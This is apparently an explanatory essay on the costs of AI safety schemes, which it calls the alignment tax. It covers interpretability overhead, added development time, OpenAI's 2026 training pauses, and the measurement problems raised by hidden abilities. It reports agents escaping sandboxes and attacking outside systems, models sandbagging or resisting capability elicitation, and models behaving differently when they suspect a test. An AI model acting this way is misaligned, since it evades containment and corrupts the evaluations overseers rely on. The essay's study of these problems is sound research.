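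Tigges and colleagues call the effect of the 2.9% rise in loss modest, but the GPT-4 result is a reason to convert the rise into computation before judging it. On the invented curve above, a 2.9% rise takes the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, the loss of a model with about a quarter of the computation. The real figure depends on the model's own curve. As with the autoencoder, users lose nothing unless somebody switches those neurons off. But descriptions of the strong activity don't cover whatever the weak activity contributes.

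Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through ordinary neurons and found that these gave as sparse a description as autoencoders, without a second network to train. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

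The best contrary evidence concerns larger models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, but the number rose, from 14,000 to 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. What this does to the overhead depends on what has to be read. The last column here is the square of the one before it, and applies if a reader must check how every pair of active neurons interacts:

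| Family | Growth in model size | Growth in neurons needed per token | Growth in pairs of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold | 420-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold | 37-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

If checking one neuron takes a fixed amount of work, the total work of checking grows more slowly than the model in every family, so its share of the total shrinks. If interactions between pairs of neurons matter, the work grows faster than the model in the two families with the widest range of sizes. Most pairs probably don't interact much, so the actual amount of work should fall between the two columns.

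Several researchers doubt that readable neurons amount to a readable model. Nanda thinks Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, includes two more objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She doesn't expect superposition in the neurons, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel that layers use to pass information to one another.

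The two sides are partly talking about different things. A set of neuron labels is like a list of everyone's job title in a large company, which is useful but doesn't explain how the company reached a decision. Explaining a model's decision also requires understanding the connections between neurons, which weight-sparse training simplifies. If Cammarata is right, developers wouldn't need to untangle neurons, and much of the remaining work would be describing each model once. That overhead wouldn't grow with use, whereas the alternative is a hundredfold increase in compute for every query. Developers would still have to trace how the neurons work together.

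### What a readable model is worth

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested uses for readable neurons. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, and changing their activity steered a model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. A developer who relied on test scores alone might have released a model treated with one of these methods, believing the knowledge was gone.

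However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's probe already screens internal activity for about 1% extra computation, including the filter, and using it doesn't require understanding the model. Interpretability is therefore worth the extra training compute mainly where developers have no labelled examples because they don't know what they are looking for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with the field's original aims, which included anticipating problems in models that didn't exist yet.

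Current circuits fall well short of that. Gao and colleagues chose their 20 tasks in advance, and some units in the quotation-mark circuit respond to other things in ordinary code. A circuit traced on familiar examples might not show what the same units do when a rare input triggers a hidden behaviour. After finding a bad motive, the developer would still have to retrain the model to remove it and accept any resulting loss of ability. For now, the models that people can read most completely are small ones that complete Python code and have very little ability to do harm.

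## Extra development time: forecasts and observed delays

A developer with enough money can buy more computing power but can't always shorten a delay, because engineers have to train a model before they can test it, and test it before they can fix the problems they find. Leike's time-to-deployment tax is this kind of delay.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a minimum for the extra development time in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can.) He compared two projects with similar computing power and access to the same ideas about making AI capable. One is in a hurry but careful enough to keep its chance of producing an aligned advanced AI above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed that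 the careful project ordinarily needs at least 50% more serial time (the time taken by steps that have to follow one another) or two more years, whichever is less.

If the corner-cutting project takes T years, the careful one therefore takes at least

$$T + \min(0.5\,T,\ 2)$$

| Corner-cutting project | 50% of that time | Minimum delay | Careful project | Minimum overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 50% |
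| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years | 20% |

The minimum delay is 50% of the development time for projects of up to four years, and two years for longer ones. Because this is only a minimum, a careful version of a ten-year project could take 20 years without contradicting the proposition. The claim is modest for short projects. If AI systems do most of the research and the corner-cutting project takes 200 days, a delay of 100 days is enough to make the proposition true. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a delay of that length is also enough to lose the race.

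The corner-cutting project builds an unlimited superintelligence, while the careful one may build something weaker and would then need more time to catch up. A project also counts as careful even if it has almost a three in four chance of failing, and most people would want better odds. So even if the proposition is barely true, the overhead against an equally capable, perfectly helpful system could be well over 50%.

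### Where the time would go

Yudkowsky was writing for people who accept that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but who doubt that giving it the right one would take much longer. He thought the careful project would have to build parts the other could skip, such as monitoring tools and a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. He also expected the careful project to test for longer, and to stop and investigate surprises that the other would patch over.

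The project would also have to give up some shortcuts. It couldn't simply use an enormous neural network for a component that people need to understand. It couldn't let the AI improve itself freely, so programmers would have to build by hand some of what the rival's system would build for itself. And it might avoid renting computers from Amazon, because that would mean trusting Amazon with the code and putting the AI closer to the internet.

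Human approval is the most clearly serial item on his list. If people must review every major event, the system can't work faster than they can review, whatever hardware it runs on.

Yudkowsky did not estimate how long these items would take, but he expected at least one important idea to need 500% more work than planned. If that idea was planned to take 10% of the schedule, the extra work would add 50% to the total, enough to reach the 50% threshold by itself. He also recalled an experiment in which students gave the same "average case" and "best case" estimates for finishing their work, then took slightly longer than their "worst case" estimates. He suspected that people who expect little delay from alignment are making the same mistake.

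### Rockets, operating systems and trained models

The 50% comes mainly from comparisons with other kinds of engineering. Yudkowsky thought it normal for a project to take at least 50% longer if it has strict safety requirements of any kind, or must work the first time in conditions nobody can test. His examples include space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch, and some NASA software, which was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line. He also cited OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers keep the code small so that they can check it. He guessed that this adds "a lot more than 50%" to the time needed to develop each function.

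The NASA figure is the most striking but the least useful for estimating extra development time. It measures cost per line, and a project can often spend money faster by hiring more reviewers, so it doesn't imply that the software took 100 times as long. A trained model also has few lines of code to review. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote. Weight-sparse training comes closest to making those weights reviewable, but it needs at least 100 times as much computation, and developers of the largest models haven't trained them this way. They use the enormous neural network that Yudkowsky's careful project would have avoided, then try to make it behave well through training and monitoring.

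Training also makes it possible to add a property late. OpenAI made GPT-3 follow instructions after pretraining, whereas OpenBSD's developers have to build security into each function. Yudkowsky asked whether a project manager could take 10% more time and add a deep feature that affects every part of a system. If Leike's guess is right, InstructGPT's extra cost in money was fairly close to 10%, though it met a much lower standard of reliability than Yudkowsky had in mind.

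The space probe comparison works only when a single failure can't be repaired. A company can retrain or withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't undo an attack that its model has already carried out on someone else's computers. Such an attack can happen during training, before the model is released.

Yudkowsky's examples, such as OpenBSD, apply better to the software around a model than to the model itself, because the barriers that keep a model off the internet are ordinary code and settings that engineers can check line by line.

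### InstructGPT's nine months

Leike estimated that aligning InstructGPT took 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost and nine months of work, later cut to three months. This is the best early record of how long alignment took in practice. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists seven steps in the process, from collecting prompts and example answers to training on human ratings and evaluating the result. Because these steps follow one another, a small team can complete them at little cost and still take most of a year.

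Leike didn't say how long GPT-3 took to develop. If it took 18 months or less, nine months of alignment work was a delay of at least 50%, which is Yudkowsky's threshold. A three-month alignment process reaches that threshold only if the model takes six months or less to develop.

All nine months count as extra development time relative to the ideal counterpart, because it would have been helpful from the start. The delay is shorter relative to a corner-cutting rival, which would also want a model that follows instructions and would do much of the same work. But InstructGPT is weak evidence about how long Yudkowsky's careful project would be delayed, because that project has to avoid catastrophe with a far more capable system.

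Leike didn't expect the fall to three months to last, because current techniques will stop working on more capable models. Once people struggle to judge a model's work, developers will need AI systems to help evaluate it, and in 2022 the infrastructure for that was unfinished. He added that if alignment couldn't keep up with capabilities, "we'd have to slow down or pause AI progress".

### The pauses of 2026

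Four years later, OpenAI paused some of its own work after one of its safety tests turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the pauses. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many jobs involving a new model, Astra, were waiting for more secure computing environments.

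The second pause began with a training task in which an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. On 20 September the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and reached a public chatbot. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

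OpenAI has since made checks a routine part of development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The September run already had a safety case, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

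In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said that requiring stronger evidence slows releases, and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

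Yudkowsky's list included several of these measures, such as separate AI monitors, isolation from the internet and a readiness to stop. Human approval has been less of a bottleneck than he feared, because people mostly respond to alarms. Under the August rules, staff must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

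### From 25 days to an overhead

The August pause lasted 14 days and the September one 11, a total of 25 days, or 6.8% of a year. If the other 340 days were productive, the overhead is 25/340, or 7.4%. The total may be a little lower, because OpenAI seems to have decided on the wider September pause only around the 25th. If so, most of the work affected in September stopped for about six days, and the total is about 20 days, or 5.5% of a year.

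Both pauses fell almost entirely between July and September, and together they took up about 27% of those three months. If every quarter went the same way, development would take about 37% longer, which is less than Yudkowsky's 50%. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but nobody knows how often.

Counting only the days of pause understates the delay. The largest run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, and OpenAI didn't say for how long. The run that it stopped in September won't resume, and a new one will replace it. If the old run had been going for 30 days (an invented figure), the incident set that run back 41 days instead of 11. The next release date alone would not show the August delay either. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,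 said the slowdown would affect later releases but not the next one.

Some safety measures also use resources continually, even when development isn't paused. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the model use it monitors, which slows research if computing power is scarce. Anthropic's filter for weapons information adds only about 1% to computation, but OpenAI's system has to investigate long sequences of actions by agents with tools. Safety work also takes staff time. 北京商报 reports that after similar incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training.

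Reviews could add more delay than the pauses did. If each of the two moves between stages needed a two-week review, every model would arrive 28 days later. This wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent, because a company can review one model while it trains the next. The delay would stay at 28 days as long as more capable models didn't need longer reviews.

Other factors make 25 days an overestimate. Neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's work, and staff used the time to strengthen security, some of which the company would have needed against human attackers anyway. 刘 also reports that online commenters suspected a safety pause could be an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two reasons is behind a pause.

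The larger difficulty is that nobody ran the corner-cutting project for comparison. Part of OpenAI's delay came from repairing defences that a more careful company might have built earlier, so the pauses partly measure time lost by hurrying. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. A project that cut every corner would probably face more such interruptions.

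## How well real systems can stand in for the ideal one

Nobody can run the ideal system, so any estimate of alignment overhead has to use a real system as a stand-in. The comparison is still informative because the ideal system could always copy what the stand-in does.

Suppose a job takes a safe assistant 132 hours and a stand-in with the same abilities 120. The counterpart needs at most 120 hours, since it could work exactly as the stand-in did, so the assistant's overhead is at least 10%. If someone later finds a way to do the job in 105 hours with the same abilities, the overhead is at least 26%. In general, if S is the time under the safety scheme, T the counterpart's time and $T_r$ the stand-in's, then

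$$\frac{S}{T}-1 \;\ge\; \frac{S}{T_r}-1 \quad\text{because}\quad T\le T_r$$

A real system that falls short of the ideal one gives a lower bound on the overhead, and a better stand-in raises that bound. The bound fails if the stand-in has abilities that the ideal system lacks, or if people accept worse work from the stand-in as finished.

An upper bound is harder to get, because somebody has to show that the same abilities could *not* have done the job faster than some limit. There are a few ways to do this:

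- **A theorem.** The debate over 1,024 expense claims has an overhead of at most 100%, because nobody can check that many claims in fewer than 1,024 steps.
- **A maximum score.** A model that scores 75% on a test can't be more than 25 points below its counterpart. This limits the loss in points, but not the computation needed to win those points back.
- **A stronger system.** If a far more capable model does the job in 80 hours, and the counterpart couldn't have been faster, the overhead is at most 65%. But the stronger model may be wasting its abilities too, so the second condition is hard to check.

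### Five stand-ins and their biases

| Stand-in | Likely error in the estimated overhead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Too low, often below zero | It has the abilities but doesn't try to help |
| Model with refusals removed | Too low | It lacks anything that safety training erased |
| Model trained on correct answers | Too low if training leaves some ability unused, too high if it teaches something new | Training can both draw out an ability and add to it |
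| Skilled human | Either way, possibly by a lot | People and AI systems are good at different things |
| Corner-cutting project | Usually too low | It also spends time getting its system to follow instructions |

Some of these errors can reverse and make the overhead look too high. This happens with a model whose refusals have been removed if the test includes requests that the counterpart would also turn down, which is why Yoon and colleagues used only harmless requests. They also repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints, so that their conclusions didn't depend entirely on the removal procedure. The same error occurs with a corner-cutting project if people count its unsound work as finished.

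Comparing a system with a human can produce the largest error. Christiano avoided this problem by giving his black boxes the same level of ability as Hugh, but no real system matches a person that closely. Suppose a lawyer needs 40 hours to search a large archive, an AI system under a safety scheme needs two, and its ideal counterpart would need one. The scheme's true overhead is 100%, because the system takes twice as long as its ideal counterpart, but comparing it with the lawyer gives an overhead of −95%.

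The base model's bias explains most reports of a negative alignment tax. In an invented example, a base model scores 40% on a test and 60% after safety training. Training it on correct answers would bring it to 75%, and the ideal counterpart, which makes the best possible use of the model's abilities, would score 80%. The tax is −20 points against the base model, 15 against the model trained on correct answers and 20 against the counterpart. It can't be negative against the counterpart, because the counterpart could always answer as the safe model does.

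A safety scheme could still beat that reference if its training data also taught the model something, such as new mathematics. A fair comparison would then require teaching the reference the same material.

### Can anyone say how uncompetitive a scheme is?

Christiano thinks people can easily recognise a plausibly competitive scheme, but will find it very hard to predict how far an uncompetitive one will fall behind. For example, if a scheme forbids developers to use some technique, rivals who use it will clearly have an advantage, but nobody knows in advance how much it will matter. He worries that people who try to guess will be too optimistic and decide that the disadvantage is probably tolerable.

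This claim can now be compared with measurements. For example, Anthropic's newer filter uses about 1% extra computation, and weight-sparse models use 100 to 1,000 times the computation.

The filter figure is more precise because engineers can count the operations a filter adds without knowing what the model would have done otherwise. Weight sparsity restricts the model itself, so the only way to measure its overhead is to train an unrestricted model for comparison. Even then, the estimates span a tenfold range and come from small models. Debate has a similar problem because its overhead depends on how few steps the AI system took to reach its answer, which nobody knows.

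Christiano's claim therefore holds up fairly well for restrictions, which are the schemes most likely to have large overheads. The measurements don't contradict it, because researchers made them after building the systems, while Christiano was writing about prediction. But he may have been too confident that competitive schemes are easy to recognise, since a scheme can look competitive merely because the reference system is performing below its full ability.

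### Abilities behind a password

If the reference system has an ability that nobody has drawn out, the system looks weaker than it is and the overhead looks smaller. To study this, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would produce those answers. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability. This definition makes it very difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt that nobody has tried might work.

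Their experiment had three steps:

1. They collected good answers to a set of problems, and poor answers from a much weaker model.
2. They trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.
3. They tried to recover the good answers without using the password, then compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

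The score with the password is the true maximum, which other comparisons lack. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

Training on good demonstrations usually recovered most of the locked model's hidden performance. A single demonstration was often enough on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on demonstrations from a mediocre model made the locked model better than the mediocre one, but often left it far below its full ability, no matter how many demonstrations there were.

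The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, marking answers only as right or wrong. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining errors, but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

A model trained on correct answers is therefore a good stand-in where people can supply correct answers. It is likely to fall short where the model knows more than the people training it, which is also where alignment is hardest. Greenblatt and colleagues add that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones they hid, because a password is a simple rule and because they had specially trained the strong model to do well on most of the tasks. In a small-scale test, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to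 unlock.

### Drawing out too much

Training can also overshoot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, or concealing one's true ability. One team prepared five models, some of them password-locked, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. The second team classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it was allowed to train them.

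The locked models were hard to identify but easy to unlock. One correct demonstration of a task brought out every locked model's full ability on that task. On a set of computer-security puzzles, one demonstration raised a locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from the demonstration must have come from something other than removing the lock. At noughts and crosses, many models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win every game by copying the demonstration.

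If a reference model gains 35 points when its hidden ability accounts for only 13, a safety scheme compared with it appears to reduce performance by up to 22 points more than it does. Researchers could detect this discrepancy only because they had the password. Two models with no password lock also gained 10 points on some tests after a single demonstration. The scores don't show whether they had unused ability or learned something new.

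The training also has to match the task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But in the contest, the model that hid only its skill at security puzzles showed almost no improvement on them after training on other tasks. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, and it lowered scores on most tests. A developer who removes a model's refusals can't assume the resulting model will show everything it can do.

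### Models that resist

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, tested a more realistic case, in which a model looks for security flaws in code and conceals the ones its overseer would probably miss. The overseer, a smaller model, found only about 8% of the hard flaws, while the original strong model found 71.2%.

The results for their password-locked model show how much a measured tax can depend on the effort put into the reference. The last column supposes that a model under some safety scheme finds 36% of the hard flaws, an invented figure:

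| How researchers questioned or trained the reference | Hard flaws found | Apparent loss from the safety scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.7% | −35.3 points |
| One solved example in the prompt | 13.7% | −22.3 points |
| Ten rounds of prompting by the smaller model | 39.2% | 3.2 points |
| Two training steps on the smaller model's answers | 61.4% | 25.4 points |
| None (original model, before locking) | 71.2% | 35.2 points |

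A developer who tried only the plain request would conclude that the scheme had made the model far better, while one who stopped after ten rounds of prompting would report a small tax, less than a tenth of the real one.

The same two training steps cut the *original* model's score from 71.2% to 23.5%, as it began to imitate the smaller model. So developers who don't know whether a model is hiding anything can't tell in advance whether this kind of training will raise the reference score or lower it. They can try many methods and keep the highest score, as long as they check it on fresh problems.

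Finke and colleagues then trained a model to resist these methods. It found no hard flaws under any of the prompting methods and at most 7.8% after the standard amounts of training, but in its private reasoning it still identified the flaws about as often as the original model did. Against this reference, the invented scheme would look like a gain of at least 28 points. Longer training eventually broke the resistance. The case was deliberately hard, since the researchers had prepared the model in advance for several of the methods.

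Methods for drawing out ability are improving too. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues recovered almost all of the hidden performance of ordinary password-locked models by training them first on a weak model's worked answers, then with reinforcement learning, using the weak model as judge. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the parts of a network responsible for the concealment. It compares the locked model's normal behaviour with its behaviour after researchers have written the start of its answer. The comparison doesn't use the password, because anyone who had it wouldn't need the method.

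Nobody has shown that leading models conceal abilities on this scale in ordinary tests. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers strong covert capabilities unlikely in its models, but lists the possibility that the models are stronger than it believes as a limitation of its assessment. Even a modest hidden ability can distort a measurement. If the baseline scores 60%, the system being tested scores 75% and the measured ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered is 0.75. If the true ceiling is 90%, it falls to 0.5.

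### When models suspect a test

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently in it, even without a password. In 96% of runs in one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Suspicion doesn't always change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a narrower figure from Anthropic, which looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Anthropic found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, and correcting a measured overhead would require both.

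The problem also affects coding benchmarks, which are among the tests researchers use to measure losses of ability. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed unspoken signs of suspicion in 26% of coding benchmarks and 16% of safety tests, but in less than 1% of normal use.

If both systems in a comparison gained or lost the same number of points by being tested, the error would cancel. In general,

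$$\text{measured loss} = \text{true loss} + (e_{\text{ref}} - e_{\text{safe}})$$

where each *e* is the number of points that a system scores in the test above what it would score in real use. Suppose the reference would score 80% in real use and the safe system 74%, a true loss of six points. If the reference gains five points by cheating in the test, the measured loss is 11. If it holds back and scores eight points lower, the safety scheme appears to produce a gain of two.

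Both kinds of error are plausible. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. AISI treats its counts of such attempts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some, so undetected cheating could be inflating other scores.

There is also direct evidence that the errors needn't cancel. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Adding the sentence doubled the measured difference between the models, from 23 percentage points to 46. The result comes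 from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). All six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise argues that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently, so a total such as 96% is a poor guide to the error.

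According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tests that are harder for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure this. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to weaken its response to being tested. The most direct solution is to compare systems in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do for safety behaviour. This works for a system under a safety scheme, because people already use it. But a developer can't responsibly release a version without safety training just to measure how much better it would be, so the reference score will usually still come from a test.

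## What the size of the overhead means for competitive adoption

When developers decide whether to adopt a safety scheme, they need to compare themselves with rivals who skip it, not with an ideal counterpart. Christiano argued that no developer can use an uncompetitive scheme alone, because by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and more careful developers will have to match them or lose ground. A government could impose the scheme on every developer in its country, though Christiano thought even this would be troublesome. He expected coordination between countries to be harder still, because a country that held back its own AI industry could fall behind a less prudent one. He therefore wanted researchers to reduce the overhead of safety schemes as much as they could.

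Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, describes alignment taxes ranging from 0%, for a scheme that sacrifices nothing, to infinite, when the unsafe AI can do things that the safe one can't, even with extra time, money and computation. A limited but safe AI might still be good enough to do research on safer designs, so Byrnes would reject a scheme with an infinite tax only if its AI couldn't do that.

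One commenter objected that the overhead for developers is secondary, because governments can force them to use a scheme if outsiders can check that they are using it. Byrnes agreed that easy auditing helps, but argued by analogy with ordinary taxes that more people will evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%, even if the enforcement is the same. He seems to be right unless enforcement is close to perfect, which it rarely is.

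### What customers will accept

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggested that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where several companies sell similar models. Businesses that connect their software to a model can easily switch suppliers, so a company whose model costs 10% more could lose many of them in the long run. Even a monopolist would have reason to avoid an alignment method with a high tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and a delayed release means days without sales.

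Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI launched it with more cautious restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors became more widely used. Leike noted that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, while DALL·E 2 had a waiting list for its first few months. Either difference could explain much of the gap in adoption.

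Software security provides better evidence, because engineers have measured the slowdown from security features for decades. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres et al., 2013) reviewed defences against attacks that corrupt a program's memory. It concluded that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted in working systems, and reported that some people put the limit at 5%.

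Later experience mostly fits. Google added checks to its C++ code that stop programs from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for them. The checks slowed its services by about 0.3% on average, and Google left them on. AddressSanitizer, another Google tool, catches many more memory errors but slows programs by about 73%. Developers use it widely for testing but rarely in the software they ship.

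The main exception is Meltdown, a flaw in most Intel processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. The Linux fix typically slowed computers by about 5%, and by about 30% in the worst test its developers reported. The major operating systems turned on their fixes by default anyway. The danger was concrete, and accepting the slowdown put few competitors at a disadvantage because most used the same processors.

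Anthropic's newer filter adds about 1% to the computation, well under the 10% limit. OpenAI's new monitoring, at about 20%, is above it, but OpenAI adopted it after its agents had attacked another company. The monitoring covers development as well as finished products. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost directly to customers, and buyers may tolerate an overhead they aren't billed for directly.

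The comparison with software security may be too optimistic, because a firm that accepts a slower program in exchange for security is protecting its own computers. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to pay to prevent one.

### Overhead outside the market

Leike thought that a much larger alignment tax might be bearable when AI systems do alignment research, because these systems don't have to compete on price and everyone benefits if developers share the results.

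In one scenario, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If the untaxed cost of that work is 1% of the new system's development cost, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. Leike added that this holds only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's, because otherwise the taxes compound.

In the other case, a fixed amount of research finds a solution that works for every later system. The tax then matters only if it pushes the total cost above what humanity could raise before it is too late. Suppose the research would cost $50 million without the tax and people could raise $20 billion. They could afford the research if the tax multiplied its cost by a hundred, to $5 billion, but not if it multiplied it by a thousand, to $50 billion.

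Leike concluded that, depending on the numbers, a 10-fold or even 100-fold increase in the cost of alignment work could be acceptable. A 100-fold increase would require a small initial cost. Alignment work that starts at 1% of development cost would end up costing as much as the new system, while work that starts at 0.1% would reach 10%.

### Turning a factor into a delay

A developer can also accept the overhead and arrive later. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient has twice as much of it. Suppose every developer's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and a safety scheme multiplies the amount needed for a given level of ability by k. The careful developer reaches that level once its effective compute has grown by a further factor of k. If this takes d years, then

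$$g^{d}=k \quad\text{so}\quad d=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10% overhead delays a lab by 15 days. The delay depends on the annual growth factor, g, which nobody knows exactly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that a lab's installed computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. This covers only hardware, so effective compute would grow faster. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, these estimates put g between 11 and 14, but they are two years old.

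| Factor k | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.6 days | 1.6 days |
| 1.1 | 25 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 1 year |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 3 years |

With Epoch's estimates, the delays would be about a tenth shorter than those in the last column. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of k, raising k from 10 to 100 adds the same delay as raising it from 1 to 10. A developer that trained its main models to be weight-sparse would still fall years behind, because this takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation.

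Whether a developer can accept such a delay depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the developer of the best model is three months ahead of its closest rival.

A lead of L years can offset an overhead factor of $g^L$. A three-month lead therefore offsets a factor of 1.4 if g is 4 and 1.8 if g is 10. A developer with that lead could adopt a scheme that added 40% to its training computation and stay level with its rival or slightly ahead. A scheme that doubled the computation would put it behind.

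A company's lead is hard to measure from outside because companies often have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Comparing public models can therefore understate or overstate the lead.

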